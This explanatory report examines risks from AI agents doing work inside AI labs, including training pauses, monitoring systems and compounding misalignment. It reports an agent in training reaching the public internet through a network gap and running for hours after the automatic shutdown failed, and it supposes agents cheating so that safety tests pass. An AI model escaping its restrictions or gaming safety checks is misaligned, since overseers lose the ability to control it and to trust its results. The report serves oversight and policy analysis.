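Agents' work contributes to later models. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent could do damage through such work without a long-term plan. If it cheated to make a safety test pass, as coding agents sometimes do with ordinary tests, the company could believe its next model was safer than it was.

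The Decoder quotes a warning from Anthropic that rare cases of misalignment could compound as AI builds AI, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose each generation of models would multiply the rate of misaligned actions by *g* if nobody intervened, and developers then remove a share *c* of the problem. If the rate starts at *m*, after *n* generations it is:

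*m* × [*g*(1 − *c*)]^*n*

If *g* is 2 and developers remove 40% of the problem each time, the rate grows by 20% per generation and is about six times as high after ten. If they remove 60%, the rate falls by 20% per generation and is almost 90% lower after ten. Nobody knows the value of *g* or *c*, though *c* is presumably much lower for faults that developers can't see.

The Rundown AI notes that AI companies use their models before releasing them. Older safety rules covered this stage less thoroughly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capabilities, but required them during development only if the model reached the "Critical" level. As in other organizations, having staff use an agent first limits the harm its mistakes can do.

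Outsiders can see very little of this early use. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak evidence. When METR assessed the company again in the autumn, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors.

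The evidence that competition shortens review is indirect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. A company that could slow down alone with little disadvantage would have less need for rules that bind its rivals. But neither company has published how long its reviews take, or whether they get shorter when a competitor releases a model. OpenAI also held back its training twice in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this premise.

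### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on August 18, when the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability used tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each token, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

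Restricting one model does not necessarily slow research overall. OpenAI tightened security for Astra on August 7, and over the next week the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. The shift may still have made the research safer if the other models were less dangerous.

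The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training reached the public internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on October 1, after 11 days.

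The incident exposed a weakness in OpenAI's safety case. A safety case, also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any breach. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A better case would have included evidence that OpenAI could stop the model after detecting a problem.

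On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and the company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training now takes place offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than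 two and a half hours, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order, unless the automatic stop works this time.

### Expert overseers, repeatable work and nearer dangers

AI companies employ the people who understand the models best, and few other organizations monitor their agents as closely. They might therefore catch misaligned behaviour that a hospital or a bank would miss.

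Anthropic's figures show that experts carry out little of this oversight in person. According to IT之家, one system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The low numbers could mean that agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the automated systems miss much of what they do. However skilled they are, Anthropic's experts can judge only the cases that the software selects. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

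Another objection is that faults are relatively easy to fix if someone finds them quickly, because researchers can discard code, repeat an experiment or restart training from a saved copy of the model. But repeating an experiment with the same faulty test will give the same wrong answer, and redoing the work cannot undo harm outside the company, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

The most persuasive objection is that smaller errors elsewhere could hurt people sooner. An agent that orders the wrong dose of a drug or disrupts a power supply could injure someone within hours. A fault in a training program usually reaches the public only through a later model, so the company may have months to find it.

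A fault in training could still do more harm in total. Suppose an agent's work makes the next model take one extra misaligned action in every 10 million, and customers' agents built on that model take 50 billion actions a month. The fault would cause 5,000 extra misaligned actions a month across thousands of organizations, many of which would be unable to trace the cause. By the earlier harm accounting, an average of just $20 of uncaught harm per misaligned action would match the $100,000 loss from one misdirected payment every month.

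The argument about AI development is therefore stronger about how far a hidden fault could spread than about where people would first get hurt. For now, organizations are reluctant to let agents make medical decisions and large payments alone, which also reduces the immediate danger in those areas.
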